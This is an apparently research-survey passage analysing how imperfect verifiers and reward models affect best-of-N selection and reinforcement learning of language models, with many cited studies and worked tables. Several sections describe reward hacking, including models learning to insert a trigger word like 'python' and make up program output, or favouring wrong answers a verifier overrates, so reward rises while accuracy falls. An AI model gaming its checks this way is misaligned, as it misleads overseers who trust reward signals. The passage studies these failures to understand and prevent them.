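Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average quality is often the wrong target. Human raters usually say which of two answers they prefer, so it's unclear what a numerical quality of 0.9 would mean. Sriraman and Block instead use the win rate, the probability that the returned answer beats a random answer from the starting model, with ties counting as half. They measure the score's error by how often it puts two of the starting model's answers in the wrong order.

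Judged by win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than the best alternative. These results differ from those for average quality because a rare, extraordinarily good answer can raise the average a lot but has little effect on the win rate. When answers are only right or wrong, the two standards agree.

A large N still leads to exploitation. Sriraman and Block propose a simple remedy, which is to draw N answers and return a random one from the top 1/M by score. This raises any answer's probability by at most a factor of about M, however large N is. In the opening example, choosing from the top half gives an average quality of 0.88 for large N. Choosing from the top 2% almost always returns answer C, so M needs tuning just as β does.

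Another option is soft best-of-N, which picks an answer at random from the sample but favours higher scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) found that it can reduce exploitation when the reward model is poor. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it with 75 candidates on models that choose actions from images and instructions, and found a modest benefit. No single setting gave both the highest number of safely completed tasks and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error.

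### Scores from the model itself

How well best-of-N works in self-verification depends heavily on which self-reward the developer uses. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) reports results for 40 answers per question from Qwen2.5-3B. On GSM8K, choosing the answer with the highest log-probability gave 42.8% accuracy, while a majority vote gave 90.2%. Dividing the log-probability by answer length barely helped.

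A better self-reward can still stop being useful as N grows. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) scored answers with a probe, which reads a score from the model's internal activations. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the results were:

| N | At least one correct answer | Accuracy of the highest-scoring answer | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 86.0% | 77.8% | 76.8% |
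| 32 | 87.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% |

Doubling the number of sampled answers produced a correct one for more questions, but choosing among them with the probe did not raise accuracy. The share of questions with at least one correct answer exceeded the share for which the probe chose a correct answer by 2.4 points at N = 2 and 10.1 points at N = 32. This is not yet exploitation, because accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

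### Resampling until a verifier accepts

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a developer who keeps drawing answers until a verifier accepts one. Their verifier was the tests included with HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks. They counted a program as correct if it also passed the far more thorough tests of HumanEval+.

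Weaker models produced more false positives, meaning programs that passed the basic tests but failed the thorough ones. For some models, even unlimited resampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of the accepted programs were wrong.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that this pattern can arise even if the verifier is equally strict with every model. If the verifier accepts all correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, 9% of the accepted answers are wrong for a model that is right half the time, compared with 47% for a model that is right 10% of the time.

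The risk also grows with each attempt. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a model of easy and hard tasks, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model solves an easy task with probability 0.87 and a hard one with probability 0.13, and 42% of tasks are hard. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. If it has rejected all earlier attempts, the next attempt has these probabilities:

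| Attempt | Task is hard | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

The verifier accepts most programs for easy tasks on the first attempt, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard. By the third attempt, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if computation is not a concern. If it does twice as much harm, they should stop after one. If wrong programs do no harm, more attempts always help, but accuracy only approaches 72%.

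In experiments with real programs, Stroebl and colleagues found that when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama models they plotted. They tested only code and checked it with human-written tests, so the best number may differ for a model that checks its own work.

A few attempts are safe if false acceptances are rare. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N times the average false positive rate (FPR). With five attempts and an FPR of 1%, the loss is at most five percentage points. With an FPR of 25%, the bound reaches 100 percentage points at four attempts and is no longer informative.

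Sampling many answers also changes the training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* points out that a large N adds solutions that almost never pass the verifier and that a small sample would miss. Many of these come from problems the model rarely solves, where an accepted solution is most likely to be wrong.

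## Verifier errors that are extreme or opposed to quality

The bound on best-of-N depends on the average size of the verifier's errors. Two verifiers with equally large errors can still behave very differently under strong selection, because one of them may make rare, enormous errors or overrate mainly bad answers. A simple way to study this is to write

score = quality + error

and treat quality and error as random quantities that vary from answer to answer. For now, neither has to stay between 0 and 1.

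### Normally distributed errors

Suppose that quality and error are jointly normal, with averages of zero. Let σ be the standard deviation of quality, τ the standard deviation of the error, and ρ the correlation between the two. With jointly normal quantities, the average of one is a straight-line function of the other, so

average quality at score s = s × Cov(quality, score) / Var(score)

The variance is positive, so the covariance decides the direction. Because the score is the sum of quality and error,

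Cov(quality, score) = σ² + ρστ = σ(σ + ρτ)

Average quality therefore rises with the score exactly when

ρ > −σ/τ

Take an error twice as spread out as quality, with σ = 1 and τ = 2. The threshold is then −0.5. The highest of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51 on average, which gives these results for best-of-100:

| Correlation ρ | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
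| 0 | 5.6 | 1.12 |
| −0.4 | 4.6 | 0.27 |
| −0.5 | 4.3 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 4.0 | −0.31 |

At ρ = 0, error accounts for 80% of the variance in the score, but selection still raises quality by more than a standard deviation. In this model, a large error alone does not make selection reduce quality. At ρ = −0.6, selection reduces quality even though the winner's score is very high.

Answers of quality v have an average score of v(1 + ρτ/σ), so when the correlation ρ is below the threshold, better answers get lower scores on average. This cannot happen if the error is less spread out than quality, because the threshold is then below −1, the lowest possible correlation.

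The exponential tilt has the same threshold because it shifts average quality by Cov(quality, score) / β. Stronger selection only magnifies the effect of weak selection, so this model cannot explain why quality often rises at first and falls later.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same slope for answers that score above a high cutoff. They also prove that the correlation between score and quality among those answers shrinks toward zero as the cutoff rises, even when average quality keeps improving. A weak correlation among the top answers therefore doesn't prove exploitation. With ρ = 0 in the example, the correlation is 0.45 over all answers and 0.13 among those scoring more than three standard deviations above average.

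### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−kx) with k > 0. Otherwise its tail is light. The normal distribution has a light tail, and the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 10 is about 10⁻²³. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, the tail is heavy, and the chance of exceeding 10 is 0.001.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty offers little protection when the score has a heavy tail. For any target average score and any limit on KL divergence above zero, some model reaches the target while staying within the limit.

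The proof constructs such a model. Pick a large cutoff t and raise the chance of a score above t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities on either side of the cutoff. This adds at least about c to the average score, because the model gains at least t with probability c/t. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) × log((c/t) / old chance of exceeding t)

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t rises. Here is the construction for c = 10 and a score that exceeds t with probability 1/t³:

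| Cutoff t | Old chance of exceeding t | New chance | Average score | KL from start | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 16.5 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 16.5 | 0.020 | 10⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

For a normally distributed score with the same standard deviation, raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 150.

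If quality has a light tail, a KL divergence near zero permits only a tiny change in average quality. The score can therefore grow without limit while average quality stays near its starting level, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow. Still, the usual theory of the penalty no longer applies, because the constant Z in the exponential tilt is infinite for every β.

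The result changes if the error has a light tail and is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality also has a light tail but no upper limit, the average quality of the best KL-penalised model grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The last column of the table shows that the coverage coefficient rises as the KL divergence falls, which suggests that a penalty based on coverage would catch what the KL penalty misses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the Rényi divergences, a family that includes the logarithm of this coefficient. They prove that capping a Rényi divergence limits how much the average score can rise for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. This limit does not guarantee that quality improves.

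### What a very high score reveals

Kwa and colleagues also consider a developer who keeps only the answers that score above a cutoff. If the verifier's error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the kept answers returns to the average for all answers as the cutoff rises.

To see why, suppose an answer's quality is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, with equal probability, and the verifier's error is independent of quality. A score of 10 then requires an error of 9 if the answer is right and 10 if it is wrong. The chance that the answer is right therefore depends on how much less likely the larger error is. The table gives this chance for different scores under three error distributions. The Laplace distribution has an exponential tail, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom has a heavy one.

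| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 73% | 52% |

With a heavy tail, an error of 50 is barely less likely than one of 49, so a score of 50 reveals almost nothing.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that best-of-N has the same three limits when quality is bounded and the error is independent of it. Quality approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and returns to the starting average with heavy-tailed errors. The return can be very slow. In simulations up to N = 512, quality peaked and then clearly fell for Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, but it was still rising for those with 30.

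In this model, average quality cannot fall below its starting value if the verifier's errors are independent of quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where excessive optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of the strong form by making large errors most likely on the worst answers. In one version, average quality is 1 overall but only about 0.001 among answers scoring above 30.

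### Do real scores have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The distribution of scores looked roughly normal in most tests. The result was ambiguous for Starling on random tokens, but a language model rarely writes such text.

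Sampling can miss very rare texts, so the researchers also searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. The best example they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35, yet it would raise the average score by less than 0.03. In the theorem, by contrast, a policy can inflate the score greatly with little KL divergence. A stronger search might find worse cases.

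These tests measured the score, not the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because if the error were heavy-tailed, heavy tails in quality would have to cancel it out.

More recent work mostly agrees. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tails of reward scores closely fit a normal curve across various prompts and models. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so to test their penalty they had to create heavy tails by raising scores to powers of up to 10.

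However, estimates of tail shape are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the scores that a toxicity classifier gave to text from four language models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to make the tail much heavier, a difference of 0.28 on the standard index of tail shape. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The classifier's scores also appeared to have very heavy tails, but only because they cannot exceed 1. The tails were light after Zhou converted the scores to log-odds.

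### Scores between 0 and 1

A score with an upper limit cannot have a heavy upper tail. Most self-rewards have such a limit, including vote shares, marks out of ten, the probability of the word "Correct", and log-probabilities, which cannot exceed zero. For a score between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of d can raise the average by at most √(d/2), so a small divergence cannot produce the large inflation described in the theorem.

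Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N can still exploit these scores. The guarantee for light tails does not apply because it assumes that the error is independent of quality. Suppose a right answer has quality 1 and a wrong answer has quality 0. A score between 0 and 1 can err only by underrating the right answer or overrating the wrong one. If the error had the same distribution for both, it would always be zero. Any imperfect score of this kind therefore has an error that is negatively correlated with quality.

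For a yes-or-no verifier, the condition from the normal model becomes D > 0, as in single-round filtering.

With a graded score, a positive covariance over all answers is not enough under strong selection, as the opening example showed.

"Heavy tail" sometimes has a different meaning for bounded scores. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses it to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. Its method estimates how heavy the tail is for each prompt and selects more cautiously when it is heavy. These estimates varied widely between prompts, but they measure how scores cluster, not how large the errors are.

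### Errors that vary more on wrong answers

Quality can also fall when errors are normally distributed and uncorrelated with quality. Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Right answers' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the error averages zero in both groups, so it is uncorrelated with quality. The score ranks a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time. Yet the chance that an answer is right is 69% at a score of 2, 37% at a score of 4 and 12% at a score of 5. Best-of-1,000 usually returns an answer scoring above 4, where most answers are wrong.

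Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, accuracy first rises with N and eventually falls to zero. The top wrong answer catches up at roughly

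N = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

This is about 7 in the example. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 1.2, it would be about 270,000, so a developer might never see the decline.

Kwa and colleagues give a related example in which quality is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with quality between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. They say that average quality goes to 0 as the cutoff rises, but the limit should be 1, because better answers within the middle range are still more likely to pass a high cutoff when errors are normal. In either case, middling answers with large positive errors beat the best answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality also explains why earlier experiments found exploitation even though reward models seem to have light tails.

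Gui and colleagues prove a more general version for normally distributed errors. As N grows, best-of-N converges to the quality level at which the errors vary most. If that level is below average, a large N is worse than choosing at random. In one simulation, quality peaked and then fell as N grew, even though the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

It is less clear how often this happens. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which they take as a sign that exploitation may be common. However, variance is an imperfect guide because very low scores raise it as much as very high ones, and wrong answers with low scores are harmless.

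Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The highest-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving programming. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs with a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, like the one whose score tails Kwa and colleagues had measured, lowered accuracy by 16.5 points compared with a random choice.

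For the six failing combinations, using some labelled answers to limit N raised accuracy on other prompts by 9.2 points over best-of-32. A soft version of best-of-N did almost as well. The accuracy of a reward model's top-scoring answers predicted where a limit would help, and the share of pairs the model ranked correctly was nearly as good a predictor. With only 32 answers per prompt, however, neither measure can rule out a decline at much larger N.

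## Reinforcement learning against a noisy yes-or-no verifier

A yes-or-no verifier cannot give the extreme scores that mislead best-of-N selection. Reinforcement learning brings a different risk, because it applies the verifier thousands of times to a changing model. In one round of filtering, accuracy on a prompt rises exactly when D is positive. The same rule holds throughout training if the verifier's errors are random. But D can turn negative if the model learns to produce a kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts unusually often.

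### Group-normalised rewards

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. GRPO normalises their rewards as in majority-vote training, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive normalised reward more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

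If the verifier accepts 2 of 8 answers, each accepted answer gets a normalised reward of 1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If it accepts all 8 or none, every normalised reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

### How the probability of a wrong answer changes

Rad and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every right answer to a prompt with the same probability, TPR, and every wrong one with the same probability, FPR. Let p be the probability that the model answers wrongly. As in filtering, the acceptance rate q is (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR, so the standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, right answers get an average normalised reward of (TPR − q)/σ and wrong answers get (FPR − q)/σ. The difference is D/σ, where D = TPR − FPR.

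Now suppose that training adjusts a single number z, the log-odds of a wrong answer. Raising z slightly increases the log-probability of a wrong answer at a rate of 1 − p and decreases that of a right answer at a rate of p. Training weights each of these effects by the normalised reward. Since wrong answers occur with probability p and right ones with probability 1 − p, the average push on z is

p(1 − p)(FPR − q)/σ − (1 − p)p(TPR − q)/σ = −p(1 − p)D/σ

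The probability p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as z. With a step size of η, this gives

rate of change of p = −η × (D/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except D is positive whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of D determines which way p moves. If D is positive, p falls toward 0 and the model ends up always right. If D is negative, p rises toward 1. If D is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall, but it still moves at random because each group contains only a few answers.

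### Noise and the speed of learning

The verifier from the filtering example has TPR = 0.8 and FPR = 0.4. On a prompt that the model gets right 30% of the time, this gives q = 0.52, σ = 0.50 and D/σ = 0.80. A perfect verifier would have q = 0.3, σ = 0.46 and D/σ = 2.18, so learning with the noisy verifier starts about 37% as fast. In this theory it still reaches the same end point, so Rad and colleagues describe noise as changing the rate of learning but not its outcome.

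Their rule of thumb is that training with D = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. This would be exact only if σ stayed the same, but σ depends on the kind of mistake the verifier makes. Late in training, a verifier that never rejects a right answer accepts almost everything, so σ shrinks and the normalisation magnifies the few differences that remain. The error p then falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. If the verifier sometimes rejects right answers, σ stays well above zero and p falls only in proportion to 1/t.

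With a KL penalty, different verifiers are no longer guaranteed to lead to the same final accuracy. With ordinary rewards and a penalty measured from the starting model, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(D/β). If accuracy starts at 30% and β = 0.2, a perfect verifier raises it to 98%, but a verifier with D = 0.4 raises it only to 76%, however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues find that GRPO with a penalty also settles at an intermediate accuracy.

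The equation also implies that the model cannot learn an answer whose starting probability is zero. At p = 1, the model never writes a right answer for the verifier to reward, so the factor (1 − p)² is zero. Very rare answers are nearly as hard to learn, because the model almost never writes them.

If several different answers are right, the one that starts out most likely gradually displaces the others, even with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues prove this for a version of the model with many possible answers. The remaining wrong answers instead approach equal shares.

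### The Python experiment

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program and then randomly flipped some of the results to create verifiers with different error rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps and used groups of 8 programs with no KL penalty, and they ran every setting five times. Before training, the model's accuracy on 594 other problems was 12.8%.

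The last column below gives the equation's predicted initial learning speed, relative to learning with a perfect verifier, for a prompt with this average accuracy.

| D | TPR | FPR | Final accuracy | Change in points | Change relative to perfect verifier | Predicted starting speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 73% | 52% |
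| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 40% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 23% | 23% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 8% | 0% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% | −12.6 | −158% | −7% |

The direction of change matches the theory. The equation also explains why the two verifiers with D = 0.3 gave different results. At low accuracy, a verifier that makes only false rejections accepts very few answers, so σ is small and each acceptance has a large effect. False rejections therefore slow learning less than false acceptances do, but above 50% accuracy the order reverses. Rad and colleagues instead link the difference to the late-training rates. By those rates, however, the verifier that makes only false acceptances should have done better, and it did worse.

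The collapse at D = −0.1 is much faster than the equation predicts, since it gives a loss of only about half a point over the same period. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer programs that exceeded the length limit. The training software gave those programs zero reward even if they were on the way to a right answer, which would have lowered D further.

Every noisy run was still behind when it ended, so the experiment does not show whether noisy training eventually catches up. The random flips also gave the verifier the same error rates on every program, so it had no weakness for the model to discover.

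### What runs with D = 0 can show

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a larger sweep of noise levels. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and scored it on 90 others by the share of unit tests passed, minus a penalty for answers without a code block. For each group of 16 programs, they reversed all the test results with a fixed probability. A probability of 0.3 therefore gives TPR = 0.7, FPR = 0.3 and D = 0.4. The model's score was 0.487 before training, and these are the averages late in training:

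| Chance of reversal | D | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.355 |

Scores barely fell until D dropped below 0.4, which fits the idea that random errors mainly slow learning. However, with 90 test problems and three to six runs per setting, losses of a few points at moderate noise remain possible.

The runs with D = 0 are harder to interpret because their best scores during training averaged 0.599, well above the starting score, which looks like learning from a worthless verifier. In a separate sweep, Plesner and colleagues decided independently whether to reject all passing tests in a group and whether to accept all failing ones. When each had a probability of 0.5, D was again zero, yet the best score reached 0.781.

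But these rewards still carried information, because Plesner and colleagues never reversed the penalty for a missing code block. Even at D = 0, the model could learn to finish its answer and format it properly. This could raise the score a lot, because early answers often ran out of space before reaching any code. GRPO also clips updates, which limits how much each one can change the probability of a word, and clipped updates need not cancel out even when the rewards are balanced. Reporting the best score from a run also favours chance peaks when the model is changing at random.

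These runs therefore show that the training process as a whole can be non-neutral even when D = 0 for the test results. They do not show that a model can learn correctness from verdicts that carry no information about it. They also do not confirm the prediction of no average change, because the late scores varied widely between the four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.339.

Random rewards have produced apparent gains in mathematics too. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause: some suspect that clipping strengthened useful behaviors the Qwen model already had, and others suspect that the model had already been trained on the test problems.

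Two verifiers with the same D can also have different effects on training. With 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues' best scores averaged 0.891 when they reversed every result in a group together, and 0.864 when they reversed the results of individual programs. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of all its normalised rewards, so on average the update gets smaller but keeps its direction, whereas individual reversals corrupt the comparisons within a group. Only two runs used individual reversals, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

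### When some wrong answers pass more often than right ones

The theorem assumes that the verifier accepts all wrong answers to a prompt at one rate. Here is an illustration, with invented numbers, of what can happen without that assumption:

| Group | Starting probability | Chance that the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary wrong | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Exploitable wrong | 0.01 | 0.95 |

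The overall FPR is (0.69 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.95) / 0.70 ≈ 0.21, so D starts at about 0.59. This is slightly better than the D of the language-model verifier that Gupta and Joshi describe on MATH-500.

If the verifier draws a fresh verdict each time, an answer's average reward is its acceptance rate. An exponential tilt of strength t then multiplies each group's probability by exp(t × acceptance rate) and rescales. Here t is 1/β, and it grows as training continues if each update starts from the latest model. The results are:

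| t | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Exploitable wrong | Acceptance rate | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% | 39% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 57.5% | 39.9% | 2.6% | 56% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 84.4% | 9.7% | 6.0% | 75% | 0.31 |
| 7.5 | 88.6% | 2.3% | 9.1% | 80% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 86.6% | 0.5% | 12.9% | 82% | −0.12 |
| 15 | 76.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 84% | −0.15 |
| 22.7 | 49.9% | 0.0% | 50.1% | 88% | −0.15 |
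| 40 | 6.9% | 0.0% | 93.1% | 94% | −0.15 |

Accuracy peaks near 89% at t ≈ 7.5. The exploitable group overtakes the correct one at t ≈ 22.7, and accuracy then tends to zero. The acceptance rate rises the whole time, so the reward does not reveal the fall in accuracy.

The verifier's acceptance rate for each group stays fixed, but D falls because the mix of wrong answers changes. At the start, almost all wrong answers are ordinary ones, which the verifier usually rejects. At the peak, 80% of wrong answers are exploitable, so the verifier accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. Under the tilt, accuracy changes at a rate of a(1 − a)D as t grows, where a is the current accuracy, so it peaks when D reaches zero. The sign of D shows whether accuracy is rising or falling at each moment, but a positive D at the start does not guarantee that accuracy will keep rising.

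Making the exploit rarer only delays the collapse. The exploitable group overtakes the correct group when t equals the logarithm of the starting odds divided by the difference in acceptance rates, or ln(30)/0.15 ≈ 22.7. If the exploitable group started at one in a million, it would still overtake at t ≈ 84. In practice, though, a model might never write such a rare answer during training, in which case it could not learn to exploit it.

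The example depends on the verifier rejecting some right answers. If it accepted every right answer and 95% of exploitable ones, accuracy would tend to 100%. If it accepted every answer of both kinds, the tilt would preserve their starting odds of 30 to 1, and accuracy would level off at 97%. The example also depends on the verifier giving a fresh verdict each time it judges a text. If it always gave the same verdict on the same text, the tilt would favour all accepted texts equally, and accuracy would approach the precision of one round of filtering, which is 62% here.

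### Random and exploitable errors

Controlled experiments show that the pattern of errors matters as much in practice as in the example. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its chance depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if its chance depends on anything else about the question or answer, such as its wording. With random errors, the verifier's TPR and FPR stay the same throughout training, but a model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors.

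Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random verifier errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. They then made the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models improved but remained less accurate than with the perfect verifier, and when it was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi report the final accuracy as 85.6% with the perfect verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

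With "Certainly", the models usually added the word to an otherwise normal solution, but with "python" they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with many three-word phrases and found that the result depended on how common a phrase was at the start of training and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Common phrases caused collapse if they tended to appear in wrong answers and a plateau if they tended to appear in right ones. Rare phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers usually died out.

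That last finding fits the tilt, because this verifier accepted every right answer, so no exploit could earn more reward than a right answer. Gupta and Joshi also report that the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

A lower FPR at the start did not always lead to a better result. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong sums that were close to the true one, and the FPR rose almost to 1 within about 50 steps. Accepting errors in only one direction, either too high or too low, halved the range of errors that passed but led to worse results. Egashira and colleagues think the one-sided rewards pushed the models toward systematic over- or underestimates.

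False rejections did much less damage. When the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. D started near zero and rose as the model switched to Chinese answers, which the verifier judged correctly.

Gupta and Joshi use this distinction to reconcile the studies in their survey. They call a systematic false acceptance exploitable if the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce doing so. Random errors usually slow learning, and exploitable ones cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the model cannot trigger have smaller effects. In one experiment, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged.

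The distinction explains much of the evidence but not all of it. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards at random, although D was 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with 40% of the rewards reversed, close to its 76% without noise. The evidence is also narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

Language-model verifiers can make both kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, close to the result with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and it later fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. That looks like exploitation, but Plesner and colleagues did only one run per judge and did not identify a particular trick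 the model had learned.

### Errors that repeat across prompts

The tilt can't fully explain the "python" collapse. The verifier accepted both correct answers and answers containing "python", and the tilt preserves the odds between answers with equal rewards, so it wouldn't favor "python" answers over correct ones. Real training differs from the tilt because it takes small steps on weights that all prompts share.

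Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, study the difference with 64 multiplication problems and a network small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. Their verifier accepted the right answer to each problem and exactly one wrong answer. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer, without changing the number of errors on each problem.

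At the start, about 13% of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, this percentage fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the percentage ended at 16% on average and accuracy at 84%. When each problem had separate weights, how much the problems shared accepted wrong answers made almost no difference.

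This happens because each problem on which the verifier accepts a wrong answer raises that answer's probability on all problems, while each problem on which the verifier rejects it lowers that probability. An error accepted on only one problem is therefore made less likely by all the others, whereas an error accepted on every problem, such as writing a fake program, only becomes more likely. This effect probably contributed to the "python" collapse, although Li and colleagues did not test a pretrained language model.

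The results with one shared error varied widely across the ten runs. In five, the share of accepted answers that were wrong ended below its starting level, and one run that collapsed raised the average. With a larger step size, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 points on average. More sharing led to more exploitation at every step size where training was stable, but whether exploitation rose or fell overall depended on the step size.

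Even without shared weights, ordinary gradient training departs from the tilt by favouring the more common of two answers with equal rewards. In the three-group example, this would at first help the correct answers, which start 30 times as likely as the exploitable ones, so the exploitable group would take over later than in the table.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the verifier's error rates, an obvious idea is to correct the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, develop two ways to do this. Their "backward" correction replaces each reward r with

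(r − FPR) / D

With TPR = 0.8 and FPR = 0.1, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for a right answer and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for a wrong one, matching the true rewards. But the correction divides by D = TPR − FPR, so a small D greatly magnifies the random variation in the rewards.

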